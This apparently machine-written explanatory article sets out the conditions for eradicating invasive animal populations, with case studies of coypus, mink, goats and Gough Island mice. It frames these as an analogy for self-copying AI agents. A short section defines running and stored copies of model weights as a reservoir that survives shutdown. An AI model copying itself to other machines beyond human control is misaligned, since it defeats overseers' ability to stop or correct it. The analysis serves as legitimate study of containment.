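# When a Whole Invasive Population Can Be Eradicated, and Whether the Conditions Hold for Self-Copying AI Agents

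## What eradication means and the conditions it must meet

An invasive species is a plant, animal or other organism that people have carried outside its native range, where it spreads and does damage. Bomford and O'Brien's *Eradication of Australia's Vertebrate Pests* defines eradication as the complete and permanent removal of every wild population of a species from a defined area, in a campaign with a time limit. The main alternative is continuing control, which means killing or removing part of the population every year indefinitely. Eradication costs much more at the outset, but if it succeeds, it permanently ends both the damage and the spending on control. The question of whether anyone can find and remove every member of a spreading population also arises for programs that copy themselves between computers, including AI systems.

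The area in the definition has a boundary, so clearing one island counts even if the species thrives everywhere else. *Eradication of invasive species* (Parkes and Panetta 2009) accordingly describes removing "entire discrete populations". Epidemiologists use the word more strictly. *Possible Paths to Measles Eradication* reports that an international task force in 1993 reserved "eradication" for reducing the worldwide incidence of a disease to zero. It used "elimination" for stopping transmission in one country or region, so clearing measles from an island would count only as elimination.

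Eradication needs a time limit because a campaign without one is continuing control, even if its organisers call it eradication. The ecologist Graeme Caughley warned in 1977 that most attempts to eliminate populations had ended as "unplanned and undesired exercises in sustained yield harvesting". He meant that pest controllers were accidentally doing what foresters do on purpose when they cut roughly what has grown each year and leave the stock intact. Programmes still begin as eradication and slide by default into less ambitious goals, as Hester and Bland (2024) describe in *Prepare, Respond, and Recover*. In their example, managers in North America first tried to eradicate the emerald ash borer, a tree-killing beetle, then to contain it, then to suppress outlying populations, and finally released natural enemies to keep its numbers down.

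Eradication succeeds far more often on islands than on continents. By the mid-1990s, Bomford and O'Brien could find no campaign on any continent that had succeeded against a well-established introduced vertebrate. For islands, Spatz, Holmes and colleagues (2022), in *The global contribution of invasive vertebrate eradication*, collected 1,550 attempts on 998 islands since 1872 and report a success rate of 88%, or 1,081 of 1,227 completed attempts. That count leaves out 167 attempts after which the species came back from outside, 135 of them against rats. Counting those as failures would still give a success rate of about 78%.

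### The six criteria

Bomford and O'Brien wanted a way to tell beforehand which campaigns had a chance. They drew on the removal of feral goats from islands off New Zealand, on the campaign against coypus (large South American rodents) in England, and on Yekutiel's 1980 study of attempts to eradicate human diseases. Their list has six criteria. Three are essential, and failing any one of them dooms the attempt:

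1. The removal rate exceeds the rate of increase at all population densities.
2. There is no immigration into the area.
3. Every animal able to reproduce is at risk.

The other three conditions determine whether eradication is better than continuing control: managers can detect animals at low densities, a discounted benefit-cost analysis favours eradication, and the socio-political environment is suitable.

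Zero immigration covers animals that walk, swim or fly in, and animals that people release. Recreational hunters are thought to have released goats in Australia as quarry, and eradicating feral cats is probably hopeless wherever people keep cats as pets. A fence or a strip of intensive control around the cleared area can serve as a barrier where there is no coastline, but it costs money. At Yathong Nature Reserve in New South Wales, managers believed they had removed every resident fox from 20,400 hectares. The initial baiting cost $18,000, but keeping young foxes from moving back in cost about $16,000 a year, which eliminated most of the saving that makes eradication attractive. In California, 15 of 27 "successful" insect eradication programmes were against the same species, the oriental fruit fly.

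How far a species travels may matter more than how fast it breeds. Bomford and O'Brien cite the ecologist Michael Usher's comparison of muskrats and mink in Britain. Muskrats breed much faster than mink, but they disperse little, and the campaign against them succeeded. The campaign against mink, which disperse much further, failed.

Eradication requires that every animal capable of breeding be at risk, meaning that at least one of the methods in use can kill or remove it. No single round of trapping or poisoning has to take every animal. If some possums avoid traps and pass the habit to their young, each round of trapping leaves a larger share of trap-avoiders, and more traps of the same kind achieve less and less. The remedy is to combine methods that fail for different reasons. On Kapiti Island in New Zealand, trapping, poisoning and hunting with trained dogs together put all the possums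 at risk.

Bomford and O'Brien tried the list on three Australian cases. "Probably" in the table below marks verdicts that they gave with a question mark.

| Criterion | Rabbits, whole mainland | Feral goats, whole mainland | Foxes, Yathong reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal rate exceeds rate of increase at all densities | probably not | probably not | yes |
| Immigration is zero | yes | no | uncertain |
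| All reproductive animals at risk | probably not | probably | yes |
| Detectable at low densities | probably not | probably not | uncertain |
| Discounted benefit-cost favours eradication | no | probably not | probably |
| Suitable socio-political environment | probably | uncertain | yes |

Feral goats don't meet the condition that no new animals join the population, because domestic goats escape. Rabbits do, but eradicating them still looks hopeless because nobody has a way to find and kill the last ones across a continent.

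### How much of the population has to go each year

The criterion about rates sounds obvious, and Bomford and O'Brien call it extremely stringent. A little algebra shows why.

Let N be the number of animals, and suppose that with no removal the population multiplies by L each year. A population that grows by 75% a year has L = 1.75. Now let a campaign remove a fraction h of the animals each year. A fraction 1 − h survives, so a year later the number is

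N × L × (1 − h).

The population shrinks only if L × (1 − h) is less than 1, which rearranges to

**h > 1 − 1/L.**

The percentage removed each year can therefore be smaller than the percentage by which the population grows. Goats that increase by 75% a year decline if hunters remove more than 43% of them annually, because the 75% growth applies only to the survivors. The growth figures below are estimates that Bomford and O'Brien collected for culled populations. The last column gives the yearly removal needed to reduce a hypothetical herd of 10,000 to below one animal in five years, if both rates stay constant.

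| Species | Yearly growth | Removal that holds numbers steady | Removal that ends a herd of 10,000 in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feral pigs | 86% | 46.2% | 91.5% |
| Feral goats | 75% | 42.9% | 90.9% |
| Feral donkeys | 23% | 18.7% | 87.1% |
| Feral horses | 20% | 16.7% | 86.8% |

A campaign with a deadline must remove animals much faster than the threshold rate. Hunters who took half the goats every year would exceed the 43% threshold but would still need about 69 years to eliminate all 10,000. With a five-year deadline, the required annual removal rate is almost the same across species, and even for slow-breeding horses it is nearly nine in ten.

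Removing 91% of the goats in a year takes more than four times the effort of removing 43%, under a model from *Quantitative Decision Support for Eradication* (Gormley, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), a guide for land managers. The model gives the fraction removed as 1 − e^(−θE), where E is the total search effort and θ is the removal rate per unit of effort.

All this assumes that L and h stay constant, but in practice L tends to rise and h to fall as the population shrinks. L rises because the survivors have more food and space, so they breed more and die less. If a herd's growth went from 20% to 40% a year, the break-even removal rate would go from 17% to 29%. The cost of each kill also rises steeply, as records of helicopter shooting of feral buffalo in northern Australia show. This is partly because shooters find fewer buffalo per hour of flying over the same ground, which need not lower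 the fraction killed. That fraction falls if the survivors are warier or live in rougher country than the animals already shot, or if whoever pays for the helicopter cuts the flying hours because each kill costs more.

Caughley's accidental harvest occurs when hunters remove animals only as fast as the population replaces them. Suppose goat numbers have fallen to 1,000 and hunters can take only 43% a year at this density. The herd grows to 1,750, the hunters shoot 750, and 1,000 remain. They can repeat this indefinitely, shooting hundreds of goats a year without reducing the herd any further. The criterion includes the words "at all population densities" because a campaign can comfortably exceed the threshold for years and still stall on the last few per cent of the population.

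Small populations sometimes die out unaided, because the remaining animals cannot find mates or have a run of bad luck. Managers should not count on this, since the minimum viable population is unknown for most pests and a single fertile pair can be enough for a recovery. Bomford and O'Brien quote the New Zealand ecologist John Parkes, who reminded managers that killing 99% of a population is a failure if the aim was eradication. If a herd of 10,000 goats were reduced to 100 and then grew at 75% a year, it would be back to 10,000 in a little over eight years.

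### Succeeding without knowing it

Bomford and O'Brien class detection at low density as desirable rather than essential. Eradication can succeed without it. If poison bait reaches every rat on an island, the last rat dies whether or not anyone could have found it. But without detection, the managers can't tell whether every rat is dead or six survived. They may stop too early and lose everything they have spent, or keep baiting for years after the last rat has died.

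Managers also can't rely on trap catches alone to show whether any animals remain. They commonly plot the catch per unit of effort against the total caught so far, and take a catch rate nearing zero as a sign that eradication is near. Gormley and colleagues point out that this assumes the animals stay equally easy to detect. If the remaining animals avoid traps, the catch rate falls to zero while they are still there. Managers therefore need a second detection method alongside trapping, such as remote cameras or dogs trained to find droppings. *Towards the endgame and beyond* describes the same problem in disease campaigns, where surveillance that was good enough when cases were common may miss infection at very low incidence, leading health authorities to stop too soon.

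Even a good search that finds nothing gives only a probability. Let P be the probability, before the search, that the species has gone, and let S be the sensitivity of the search, meaning the chance that it would find the species if it were still there. Ignoring false sightings, there are two ways to find nothing. Either the species has gone, with probability P, or it is present and the searchers missed it, with probability (1 − P)(1 − S). Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

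probability of absence = P / (P + (1 − P)(1 − S)).

If S is zero, the answer is P. Managers with no way to detect rats are no more confident after ten years without seeing one than on the day they stopped baiting. If they have a usable search, a better removal campaign reduces the searching needed to reach a given confidence. A manager who starts at 50% confidence needs a search with 90% sensitivity to reach about 91%, while one who starts at 80% needs only 60% sensitivity. The starting figure is the weak point in this calculation because it may come from past campaigns, simulations or only expert judgement.

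Nobody can be certain that a population is gone, so somebody has to decide what probability of eradication is high enough to stop. New Zealand typically declares an area free of bovine tuberculosis at a probability of 0.95, and so accepts that up to about one declaration in twenty may be wrong. *Using spatially explicit surveillance models* reports a 0.957 probability that a campaign had eradicated Argentine ants, after repeated surveys found none. Estimating this probability is a fairly recent practice. Parkes describes the earlier method as "wait and hope" in *Eradication and pest-free*.

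### How later lists changed the criteria

Byrom and Parkes's *Applying the seven rules for eradication to pest-free New Zealand* uses an existing framework of seven rules to examine the country's ambition to rid large areas of introduced mammals. The three critical rules are the same as before, but putting all animals at risk now comes first. That order suits dropping poison bait from aircraft to kill rodents, which can remove a population in one operation. Killing doesn't have to outpace breeding if there is only one round, so success depends almost entirely on whether that round puts every animal at risk.

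Four rules are desirable. Two carry over the earlier economic and social criteria, and a third adds that the campaign must do no net harm. Killing only possums, for example, could help plants but harm birds, because rats and stoats could increase. The fourth is stricter than the earlier criterion on detection. Survivors should be detectable, and managers should deal with them before their numbers can increase. The faster the species breeds, the less time managers have to find them.

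The criteria needed more revision for insects and other arthropods. Scientists advising New Zealand's successful campaign against the large white butterfly expanded the six criteria to nine. Butterfly eggs far outnumber adults, so a yearly head count means little. The advisers instead required the population to decline from one generation to the next at any density. Each insect must be at risk at some stage of its development, but not necessarily at every stage. Managers must also prevent emigration, since a few insects leaving the treated zone can found an undetected population. The three new criteria were a small infested area, acceptable environmental effects, and competent management with reliable records. The advisers thought a campaign could reasonably begin with several criteria unmet and develop its tools as it went. By the end, though, all the criteria except the small area and the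 favourable benefit-cost analysis would have to be substantially met, including detection.

In the foreword to *Eradications of vertebrate pests in Australia*, by Gregory, Henderson and colleagues (2014), the ecologist Daniel Simberloff points out that such lists tend to be based on cases that strikingly fit, and that their validity is hard to judge without a statistical analysis of all the data. Hester and Bland report one such analysis, of 136 programmes against invertebrates, plants and plant diseases. It tested reaction time, the size of the infested area, biological knowledge and preparedness, and whether the campaign was on an island. Only the size of the infested area was significantly related to the outcome.

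This weakens the three essential criteria less than it might seem, because they rest more on logic than on statistics. A population will persist if the methods used never reach part of it, or if newcomers keep replenishing it. A small area makes each criterion easier to meet, which is probably why size shows up so clearly in the data. The criteria don't provide the odds that a real campaign will meet them.

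### Copies of an AI model

For an AI system, we must first decide what counts as an individual. A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called its weights, and anyone with that file and suitable hardware can run it. A running copy is executing on a machine and can act, while a stored copy is an inactive file, on a disk or in a backup, that a person or program could start later. A self-copying AI agent is an AI system that installs a working copy of itself, including its weights and software, on another machine. Shutting down a running copy does not delete the stored ones. They form a reservoir, a hidden or untreated stock from which a population can regrow. In plants, the usual reservoir is seed buried in the soil.

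## Coypus in England and goats on islands: removing the last animals

By the 1930s, coypus that had escaped from fur farms were living wild in the wetlands of East Anglia, where they ate crops and fen plants and damaged riverbanks. The British government ran two campaigns against them, and only the second removed them all. *The Eradication of Coypus from Britain* (Baker, 2013) describes both. Simon Baker wrote the main scientific papers on the second campaign with Morris Gosling, who directed the government's Coypu Research Laboratory in Norwich.

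In the first campaign, from 1962 to 1965, fourteen trappers worked inwards from the edges of the coypu's range and caught about 40,000 animals. The population fell steeply, but the winter of 1962–63 was the coldest for 200 years, and at the time nobody could tell whether trapping or the cold had caused the fall. The later view, reported by Shooting UK, is that the cold caused most of the deaths and trapping mainly kept numbers down afterwards. A series of mild winters followed, and by the mid-1970s coypus were increasing again despite some continued trapping.

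### Planning the second campaign from carcasses

The laboratory opened at the start of the first campaign, and trappers sent it the bodies of the coypus they caught. By 1989 its staff had dissected more than 30,000. They worked out each animal's age and how many young the females had carried, which let them reconstruct the population in earlier years. For example, a coypu that was three years old when trapped in 1975 must have been alive in 1973. Counting all such animals gives the minimum number alive at any past date. Comparing these numbers with the weather and the number of trappers at work shows what makes the population rise or fall.

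In 1977 the government set up a Coypu Strategy Group to advise on next steps, and the laboratory gave it simulations of future coypu numbers. *Population control of coypu Myocastor coypus in Italy* (Panzacchi, Bertolino and colleagues, 2007) reports that trapping intensity had explained more of the variation in the English population's yearly decline than any other factor, so the main decision was how many trappers to employ. Trappers had also cleared a 30-kilometre stretch of the River Yare using only cage traps, which showed the group that eradication was technically possible, and it recommended a second campaign.

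The Coypu Control Organisation started work in 1981 and had ten years to finish. Hansard (1981), the record of the British Parliament, lists a manager, a part-time secretary and 27 trappers, with a salary bill of about £147,000 for the first year. Baker counts the 27 as 24 trappers and three foremen. The agriculture ministry paid half the cost, and the regional water authority and local drainage boards paid the rest.

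The law ruled out poison and spring traps, so the trappers used cages, shot the coypus they caught and released everything else. This was slow work. Conservation Evidence's *The effect of cold weather on success in trapping feral coypus*, a summary of a study that Gosling published in 1981, describes each trapper setting about 29 traps a night, four nights a week. At that rate, 24 trappers would set about 2,800 traps a week, and somebody would have to check each one the next morning. The planners assumed that methods would improve, and they did. Baker and a colleague found that cages on floating rafts were 50% more effective than cages on land.

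### Paying trappers to put themselves out of work

A trapper who catches the last coypu loses his job, so trappers on a steady wage have a reason to leave a few breeding animals, or at least not to look very hard for them. The organisers therefore offered a bonus of up to three years' pay if the coypus were gone within six years. After that, the bonus shrank in proportion to the time taken, reaching zero in 1991, when the campaign was due to end. At the first year's salaries, the full bonus for the whole staff would have cost about £440,000.

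The bonus encouraged trappers to work quickly, but also to declare the coypus eradicated too soon. To guard against this, the laboratory, a separate body, tracked progress through its own field checks and population reconstructions. Trappers recorded their effort as well as their catch, so that nobody would mistake a smaller catch caused by less trapping for a decline in coypus.

England had about 6,000 adult coypus in 1981, and trappers caught 14,007 animals in the first year. (One sentence in Panzacchi and colleagues' paper mistakenly attributes that figure to Italy, but the paper's own table gives Italy's first-year catch as 9,540.) The catch exceeded the number of adults because it included young animals, many of them born during the year. By spring 1987 almost no adults remained. The yearly catch reached zero nine years after the start. The total catch was 34,822, nearly six times the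 initial adult population, so most of the animals caught had probably been born after trapping began.

Robertson, Adriaens and colleagues (2016), in *The large-scale removal of mammalian invasive alien species in Northern Europe*, put the effort at 192 trapper-years. That equals 24 trappers working for eight years, so the force seems to have stayed at or near full strength throughout. Trappers caught nearly 600 coypus each in the first year, but by the end the cages they checked were almost always empty. An organisation that judged its trappers by their catch would have cut staff long before then.

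The weather helped again, as the 1980s had more cold winters than average. Baker attributes part of the decline to them. Cold weakens coypus and reduces breeding, but they are also less active on cold nights, which probably makes them harder to trap. It isn't clear whether 24 trappers would have been enough in a mild decade.

### The coypu that outlived the campaign

On 11 January 1989 the agriculture minister, John MacGregor, announced that the trapping programme had succeeded and closed it that day, two years before the deadline. He also warned that nobody could be certain the coypu was extinct in Britain, and that isolated animals might remain (Hansard, 1989). If the bonus declined in a straight line between 1987 and 1991, the trappers would have earned about half the maximum.

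The ministry kept three field staff to look for survivors. They put out rafts with bait and cameras and followed up reports from the public. In November 1989 a report led them to Feltwell, in Norfolk, where signs on a raft confirmed that a coypu was present. They caught it in December about four miles away, in the Little Ouse. Atkinson's *Precision Extinction* describes it as an aged male scarred from fighting. The organised search ended in March 1990.

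So at least one coypu survived for eleven months after the government declared the trapping a success. A lone old male could do no harm, but a young male and female could have restarted the population. Keeping three people on cost little compared with the whole campaign, which cost £2.5 million according to *A success story*, or about €5 million at 2000 prices according to Panzacchi and colleagues.

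In Italy, where coypus also escaped or were released from fur farms, the authorities chose continuing control. Between 1995 and 2000 they removed 220,688 coypus, more than six times the English total, and the yearly catch rose from 9,540 to 64,338. The population was still spreading at the end of that period, partly because Italian operators removed only 1.2 coypus per square kilometre a year, against 2.6 in East Anglia in 1981. Control and damage together cost about €14 million over the six years. But the Italian range covered more than 68,000 square kilometres, while the English trappers worked over about 5,400. Panzacchi and colleagues considered eradication in Italy impossible by then, so their figures show the cost of missing the chance to eradicate.

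### Why mink survived in Britain

Britain eradicated its coypus but failed to eradicate its American mink, another escapee from fur farms, even though mink breed more slowly, which should have made them easier to eradicate. Mink have one litter a year, while coypus have one every four or five months, according to Baker in *Eradicating Muskrat, Coypu and Mink from Great Britain*. Michael Usher explained the different outcomes as he did for muskrats, saying coypus were easier to eradicate because they stay close to home, while mink travel much further.

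Mink multiply slowly in the Hebrides, off the west coast of Scotland. NatureScot's *Analysis and future application of Hebridean mink project data* (2025) estimates that each adult female produces on average 0.33 female offspring that survive to independence, and that almost no mink die except in traps. If 0.33 is the yearly figure, the population would multiply by 1.33 a year without trapping, and trappers would need to remove about 25% of it each year to hold it steady, compared with 43% for goats.

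Catching mink is not especially hard either. In the Hebrides, a mink near open traps had a 15% to 30% chance of being caught each day, so the chance that it was still free after four days was between 24% (0.7⁴) and 52% (0.85⁴). NatureScot found no sign that the survivors were becoming trap-shy, so a trapper who keeps at it will eventually catch nearly all of them.

On an open mainland, however, other mink move into the places that trappers have cleared. The British campaign of 1964–69 was also tiny for the area it had to cover, and it had to deal with new escapes because mink farms were still operating. The table uses figures from Robertson and colleagues, with the last column calculated from the others.

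| Campaign | Area (km²) | Trapper-years | Animals removed | Outcome | Area per trapper-year (km²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coypu, East Anglia, 1981–89 | 19,210 | 192 | 34,822 | removed | 100 |
| Mink, Great Britain, 1964–69 | 184,000 | 77 | about 5,000 | failed | 2,390 |
| Mink, Uists (Hebrides), 2001–05 | 850 | 23.5 | 228 | removed | 36 |
| Mink, Harris and Lewis (Hebrides), 2007–13 | 2,611 | 78 | 1,514 | removed | 33 |

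The areas are outlines drawn around the outermost sightings or captures, so they include a lot of land with none of the animals. The gap is still very large. About 13 to 15 trappers at a time were trying to clear mink from the whole of Great Britain.

This complicates Usher's comparison. Mink disperse further than coypus, but the campaign against them also had about a twenty-fourth of the effort per square kilometre, and captive mink kept escaping. Robertson and colleagues find it "tempting to blame its failure on insufficient effort". Dispersal also affects how much effort is needed, since a species that spreads quickly occupies more ground before anybody acts, and all of it needs traps. The Hebridean campaigns show that trappers can remove mink when the effort is dense and the sea slows reinvasion. High mobility may even help trappers on an island, because a wandering mink passes more traps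 and no replacement arrives from outside.

The Uists still needed a buffer of continued trapping on neighbouring South Harris until trappers could clear the islands to the north. On the mainland, volunteers under professional supervision "functionally eradicated" mink from 5,853 square kilometres of eastern England within three years, Martin and Baker report in *Landscape-scale eradication of American mink*. Earlier trapping had already reduced the population, and a cordon of traps around the area kept most newcomers out. They think mink would have persisted without the cordon and better coordination.

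Across 11 successful campaigns in Britain, Ireland and Belgium, Robertson and colleagues found that area alone accounted for 88% of the variation in trapper effort (on a logarithmic scale). The number of animals removed explained no statistically significant further variation. Eleven cases is a small sample, but the result makes sense if trappers spend most of their effort searching ground that might hold an animal. Himalayan porcupines are an extreme example. A pair escaped from a wildlife park in Devon in 1969, and their descendants spread over 280 square kilometres. Only six porcupines are known to have been removed or found dead, and catching four of them took eight staff-years.

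### A herd that stops shrinking at 58

A campaign must remove animals faster than they breed at every density, and the last part of that condition is the hardest to meet. Suppose that goats multiply by 1.75 a year, as before, so that hunters must remove more than 43% annually. Suppose also that the fraction they remove depends on how many goats there are:

fraction removed = 0.8 × N / (N + 50),

where N is the number of goats before the year's hunting. When N is large, N / (N + 50) is close to 1, and hunters take nearly 80%. When there are 50 goats, it is one half, and they take 40%.

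The formula stands in for everything that lowers the fraction as goats become scarce, such as warier survivors and shrinking budgets. Starting from 10,000 goats, it gives the following:

| Year | Goats before hunting | Share removed | Goats killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 79.6% | 7,960 |
| 2 | 3,570 | 78.9% | 2,816 |
| 3 | 1,318 | 77.1% | 1,016 |
| 4 | 529 | 73.1% | 387 |
| 5 | 249 | 66.6% | 166 |
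| 6 | 145 | 59.5% | 87 |
| 8 | 83 | 50.0% | 42 |
| Eventually | 58 | 42.9% | 25 |

The first four years look like a triumph. Hunters reduce the herd by 97.5% by the start of the fifth, and anyone who extended the line on a graph would expect the last goat to die soon afterwards. Instead the decline slows and then stops. To find where, set the fraction removed equal to the break-even rate:

0.8 × N / (N + 50) = 1 − 1/1.75 = 0.4286.

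Multiplying out gives 0.8N = 0.4286N + 21.43, so N = 21.43 / 0.3714, or about 58. At that size, hunters shoot 25 goats a year, 33 survive, and their kids bring the herd back to 58.

If a lucky season cut the herd to 30, hunters would remove only 30% of it the next year, and it would grow to 37. Hunting more efficiently when goats are plentiful doesn't help much either. Raising the maximum share removed from 80% to 95% lowers the stalling point only from 58 to 41. The hunters need a second method that still works on a handful of goats. If that method removed half of the goats left after ordinary hunting, however few there were, the herd would multiply by at most 1.75 × 0.5 = 0.875 a year, so it would keep shrinking. It would still take about 16 years to fall from 58 to below one. With a method that removed 80%, it would take four years.

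Some methods, such as releasing sterile insects, become more effective as the wild population falls. Hunters gain that advantage only by changing methods as the goats become scarce.

### What slow hunting did on Raoul Island

New Zealand's campaign against feral goats on Raoul Island took 12 years, although the island covers only 2,943 hectares. Hunters came once a year, and Bomford and O'Brien describe how the gaps between culls helped the surviving goats. Goats that survived one cull had learnt to avoid hunters and dogs by the next. With fewer goats browsing, the vegetation grew back, giving the survivors more cover and food, and their birth rate doubled.

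If the goats' yearly growth doubled from 75% to 150%, the population would multiply by 2.5 each year, and the proportion hunters must remove to stop it growing would rise from 43% to 60%. Bomford and O'Brien conclude that the proportion had to double, which is more than this calculation gives. With the same hunters as in the example above, the faster breeding would make the herd stall at 150 goats instead of 58. If the goats also became harder to shoot, it would stall at an even higher number.

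The last five goats on Raoul Island cost $10,000 each to remove. Finding and removing the last one took 1,000 hunter-days, nearly three years of daily work for one person, on an island that someone could walk across in a few hours. The hunters succeeded because the island was small and no goats were arriving from elsewhere. Bomford and O'Brien use the case as a warning to anyone who hopes to clear the Australian mainland, where goats range over a far larger area.

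Planners should remove the population quickly, before survivors learn to avoid hunters and the plants recover. If the area is too big for that, managers can fence it into sections and concentrate their hunters on clearing one section at a time.

### Judas goats

Goats are social, and one that finds itself alone goes looking for company. Hunters use this to find survivors that they could not find themselves. The method works as follows:

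1. Hunters capture a goat, fit it with a radio collar and release it where survivors may be hiding. It is called a Judas goat because it betrays the others.
2. They leave it alone for long enough to find and join other goats.
3. They follow the radio signal to the group.
4. They shoot every goat except the one with the collar.
5. The Judas goat, alone again, goes off to find more companions, and the hunters repeat the process.

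Hunters no longer have to spot goats in ravines or thickets, because a wary goat that hides from people and dogs does not hide from another goat. The method's success therefore depends less on how many goats there are, which makes it a good candidate for the second method in the stalling example.

Judas goats also help hunters judge whether any other goats remain. Suppose each Judas goat has a 30% chance of joining a lone survivor in a given month. Ten of them, searching independently, would all miss it only about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰). In practice their searches are not independent, because Judas goats also join one another. Ten collared goats in a group may search no more ground than one, unless the hunters separate them.

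The biggest trials of the method took place in Ecuador's Galápagos Islands. Cruz and colleagues (2009), in *Bio-economics of Large-Scale Eradication of Feral Goats From Santiago Island, Galápagos*, report that hunters removed more than 79,000 goats from the 58,465-hectare island in less than four and a half years. Hunters on foot with trained dogs killed most of them, but Judas goats and shooting from helicopters were also critical.

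The campaign also used Mata Hari goats, female Judas goats that the team had sterilised and treated with hormones to keep them in heat for a long period. They attracted males that might have ignored an ordinary Judas goat, and Cruz and colleagues think this probably made the campaign shorter and cheaper. Sterilisation also prevented them from adding kids to the population.

Eradicating the goats on Santiago cost about $6.1 million. A third of that, $2.0 million, went on the last 1,000 goats, roughly 1% of the total. They cost $2,000 each to remove, compared with around $50 each for the first 78,000. The team spent another $467,064 on monitoring to confirm that none remained. A budget that assumed $50 per goat throughout would have run out with hundreds still alive.

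Santiago was part of Project Isabela, which also cleared goats from the northern part of Isabela, the largest island in the group. Carrion and colleagues (2011) report in *Archipelago-Wide Island Restoration in the Galápagos Islands* that the whole project removed more than 140,000 goats from over 500,000 hectares for $10.5 million. Subtracting Santiago's cost leaves about $4.4 million for the rest of the project, which covered more than seven times Santiago's area. Carrion and colleagues see money, bureaucracy and political support as the main limits on eradicating goats from islands of this size, which was once thought impossible.

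The Judas technique does not work for animals that prefer to be alone. Bomford and O'Brien report that it fails for feral pigs for this reason, since a radio-collared pig may lead hunters only to itself. It can also miss some goats. Females that live and breed on their own may never meet a Judas goat, and at very low densities a collared goat may not find every straggler. Campaigns therefore still use dogs and helicopters alongside it.

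### People who protect goats or put them back

A lawsuit can stop an eradication even when the hunters have the right methods. When the United States Navy tried to shoot the feral goats on San Clemente Island, off California, from helicopters, a group called Give Our Animals Time sued. The Navy then had to use only non-lethal methods, which did not work. Such a delay sets back the eradication even if the hunters later get permission to resume, because the goats breed in the meantime.

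In the Galápagos the bigger problem was people who brought goats back. Carrion and colleagues report that reintroductions had been common over the previous decade, and that some were deliberate. One person who releases a few goats can undo a campaign that cost millions. At 75% growth a year, ten unnoticed goats become more than 160 in five years and about 2,700 in ten. Removing them early means sending hunters to search a large island for very few animals, which is the expensive part of an eradication. Carrion and colleagues say that correcting deliberate releases takes a lot of money and staff.

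Hunting on a cleared island can't stop people from releasing goats there again. The Galápagos authorities therefore decided to remove goats from the rest of the archipelago, so that people would have fewer nearby goats to transport by boat. In 2011 feral goats remained on three islands, and hunters were working to remove them. Carrion and colleagues expected this to reduce the risk only in the short term. For the longer term they looked to education and better governance, since people could always bring goats from somewhere else.

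## Mice on Gough Island: putting every animal at risk

Goat hunters can come back every season until the last goat is dead, but mice breed too fast for that. On Gough Island, in the South Atlantic, mice start breeding by eight weeks old and typically have at least six young in a litter, according to *MacGillivray's Prions* (2023) by the RSPB, the British bird charity that led the attempt to eradicate them. Managers therefore try to kill all the rodents on an island in one operation lasting weeks or a few months. Helicopters spread poisoned bait over the whole island, and every mouse has to find and eat a lethal dose.

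This demands an extraordinary kill rate. Suppose an island has 200,000 mice, and each independently has a chance q of surviving. The chance that none survives is

(1 − q)^200,000 ≈ e^(−200,000q).

Bait that kills 99.99% of 200,000 mice leaves about 20 alive. For a 95% chance of killing them all, each mouse's chance of surviving must be no more than about one in four million.

Managers usually spread bait twice. How much the second application helps depends on why some mice survived the first. If 20 mice survived by chance, another application with a 99.99% kill rate would almost certainly kill them all. If they live where no bait lands, or won't eat it, an identical second application will kill none of them.

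### Setting the dose

Gough covers about 6,500 hectares and has mountains, 300-metre cliffs and more than three metres of rain a year. Mice have lived there since at least 1888. They are about twice the usual size and eat seabird chicks, and they sometimes attack adult albatrosses. Araceli Samaniego, the eradication operation's technical adviser, cites estimates in *A lesson for planning rodent eradications* (2022) that the mice kill up to two million birds a year. Between 2014 and 2020, only about 6% of monitored nests of MacGillivray's prion, a small burrowing seabird, produced a fledged chick.

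*Mouse eradication using aerial baiting* (Broome, Golding and colleagues, 2017) sets out the advice of New Zealand's conservation department, which has the most experience with this method. Bait must reach every mouse territory and stay available for several days. The helicopter carries a bucket with a spinning disc that throws pellets up to 50 metres to either side. Pilots fly parallel lines, normally with a 50% overlap, so each piece of ground gets bait from two passes. If a pilot drifts off course, the result is a thinly baited strip instead of a bare one. Pilots also make extra passes along the coast, and sometimes over steep cliffs, because cliffs have more surface than a map shows and pellets fall down them.

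The bait contained brodifacoum, which stops blood from clotting. It takes days to cause symptoms, so a mouse can eat a lethal dose before it feels ill and learns to avoid the pellets.

Each pellet on Gough weighed two grams. The target of 8 kg per hectare therefore meant 4,000 pellets per hectare, or two for every five square metres. Samaniego describes this as standard practice for temperate islands. Earlier trials on Gough had also suggested that animals other than mice would eat very little of the bait. But some successful operations had used more:

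| Island | Area treated (ha) | Target | Bait per application (kg/ha) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macquarie, 2011 | 13,182 | ship rats and mice | 12–22, twice | removed |
| Antipodes, 2016 | 2,025 | mice | 16, then 8 | removed |
| South Georgia, from 2011 | 96,800 | Norway rats and mice | 2–6.5, once, for rats in 2011 | removed |
| Gough, 2021 | 6,500 | mice | 8, twice, plus 10–12 in some areas | failed |

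The low bait rate that worked for rats on South Georgia may not work for mice. Mice need more brodifacoum for their body weight than rats do, and they usually have smaller home ranges, so each mouse comes across fewer pellets.

### Bait that vanished in five days

In *Now, we wait*, McClelland (2021), the operations manager, describes fearing that the weather would prevent even one complete application. Pilots needed a day without rain or strong wind, no cloud over the ground they were treating, and no heavy rain in the forecast for the next few days. July had only two suitable days. Managers normally make the first application as good as possible and treat the second as a top-up. McClelland instead concentrated on finishing the first and applied stricter standards to the second.

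At first the poison seemed to have worked. *Detections of house mice on Gough Island approach zero within days* (Samaniego, Stevens and colleagues, 2022) reports that detections by ten cameras around the island's weather station fell from 9.6 per camera per night just before baiting to none on the fourth night. *The Ground Baiting Component of the Gough Island House Mouse Eradication Attempt* (Samaniego, Callender and McClelland, 2023) reports that trapping success around the station also fell, from 57% the day before baiting to zero a week later.

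But the bait was also disappearing. Samaniego's team searched 157 one-metre plots in the southern lowlands about three weeks after the first application and found no pellets. Five days after the second application, 90% of plots were empty, and only about 2 kg per hectare remained of the 11.7 kg that had landed there. Non-native slugs were apparently eating most of it. The managers used their reserve bait to treat the riskiest areas a third time, and about 10.5 kg per hectare disappeared in four nights.

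In early July, more than three weeks after the first bait application, cameras recorded two mice in a seabird cave. The mice kept trying to reach poison pellets that the researchers had put inside small cages as lures, and the cameras stopped recording them on the night of the second application. Samaniego and colleagues think the mice may have missed the first application.

McClelland left the island believing all the mice were dead. He expected to wait about three years for confirmation, because survivors would be hard to detect until their numbers grew. But on 11 December 2021, a camera that staff had put up to watch moorhens filmed a mouse about 300 metres from the station. The team then caught four more in two other places, and RSPB's *Saving species from extinction* acknowledged that the eradication had failed.

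### Why some mice survived

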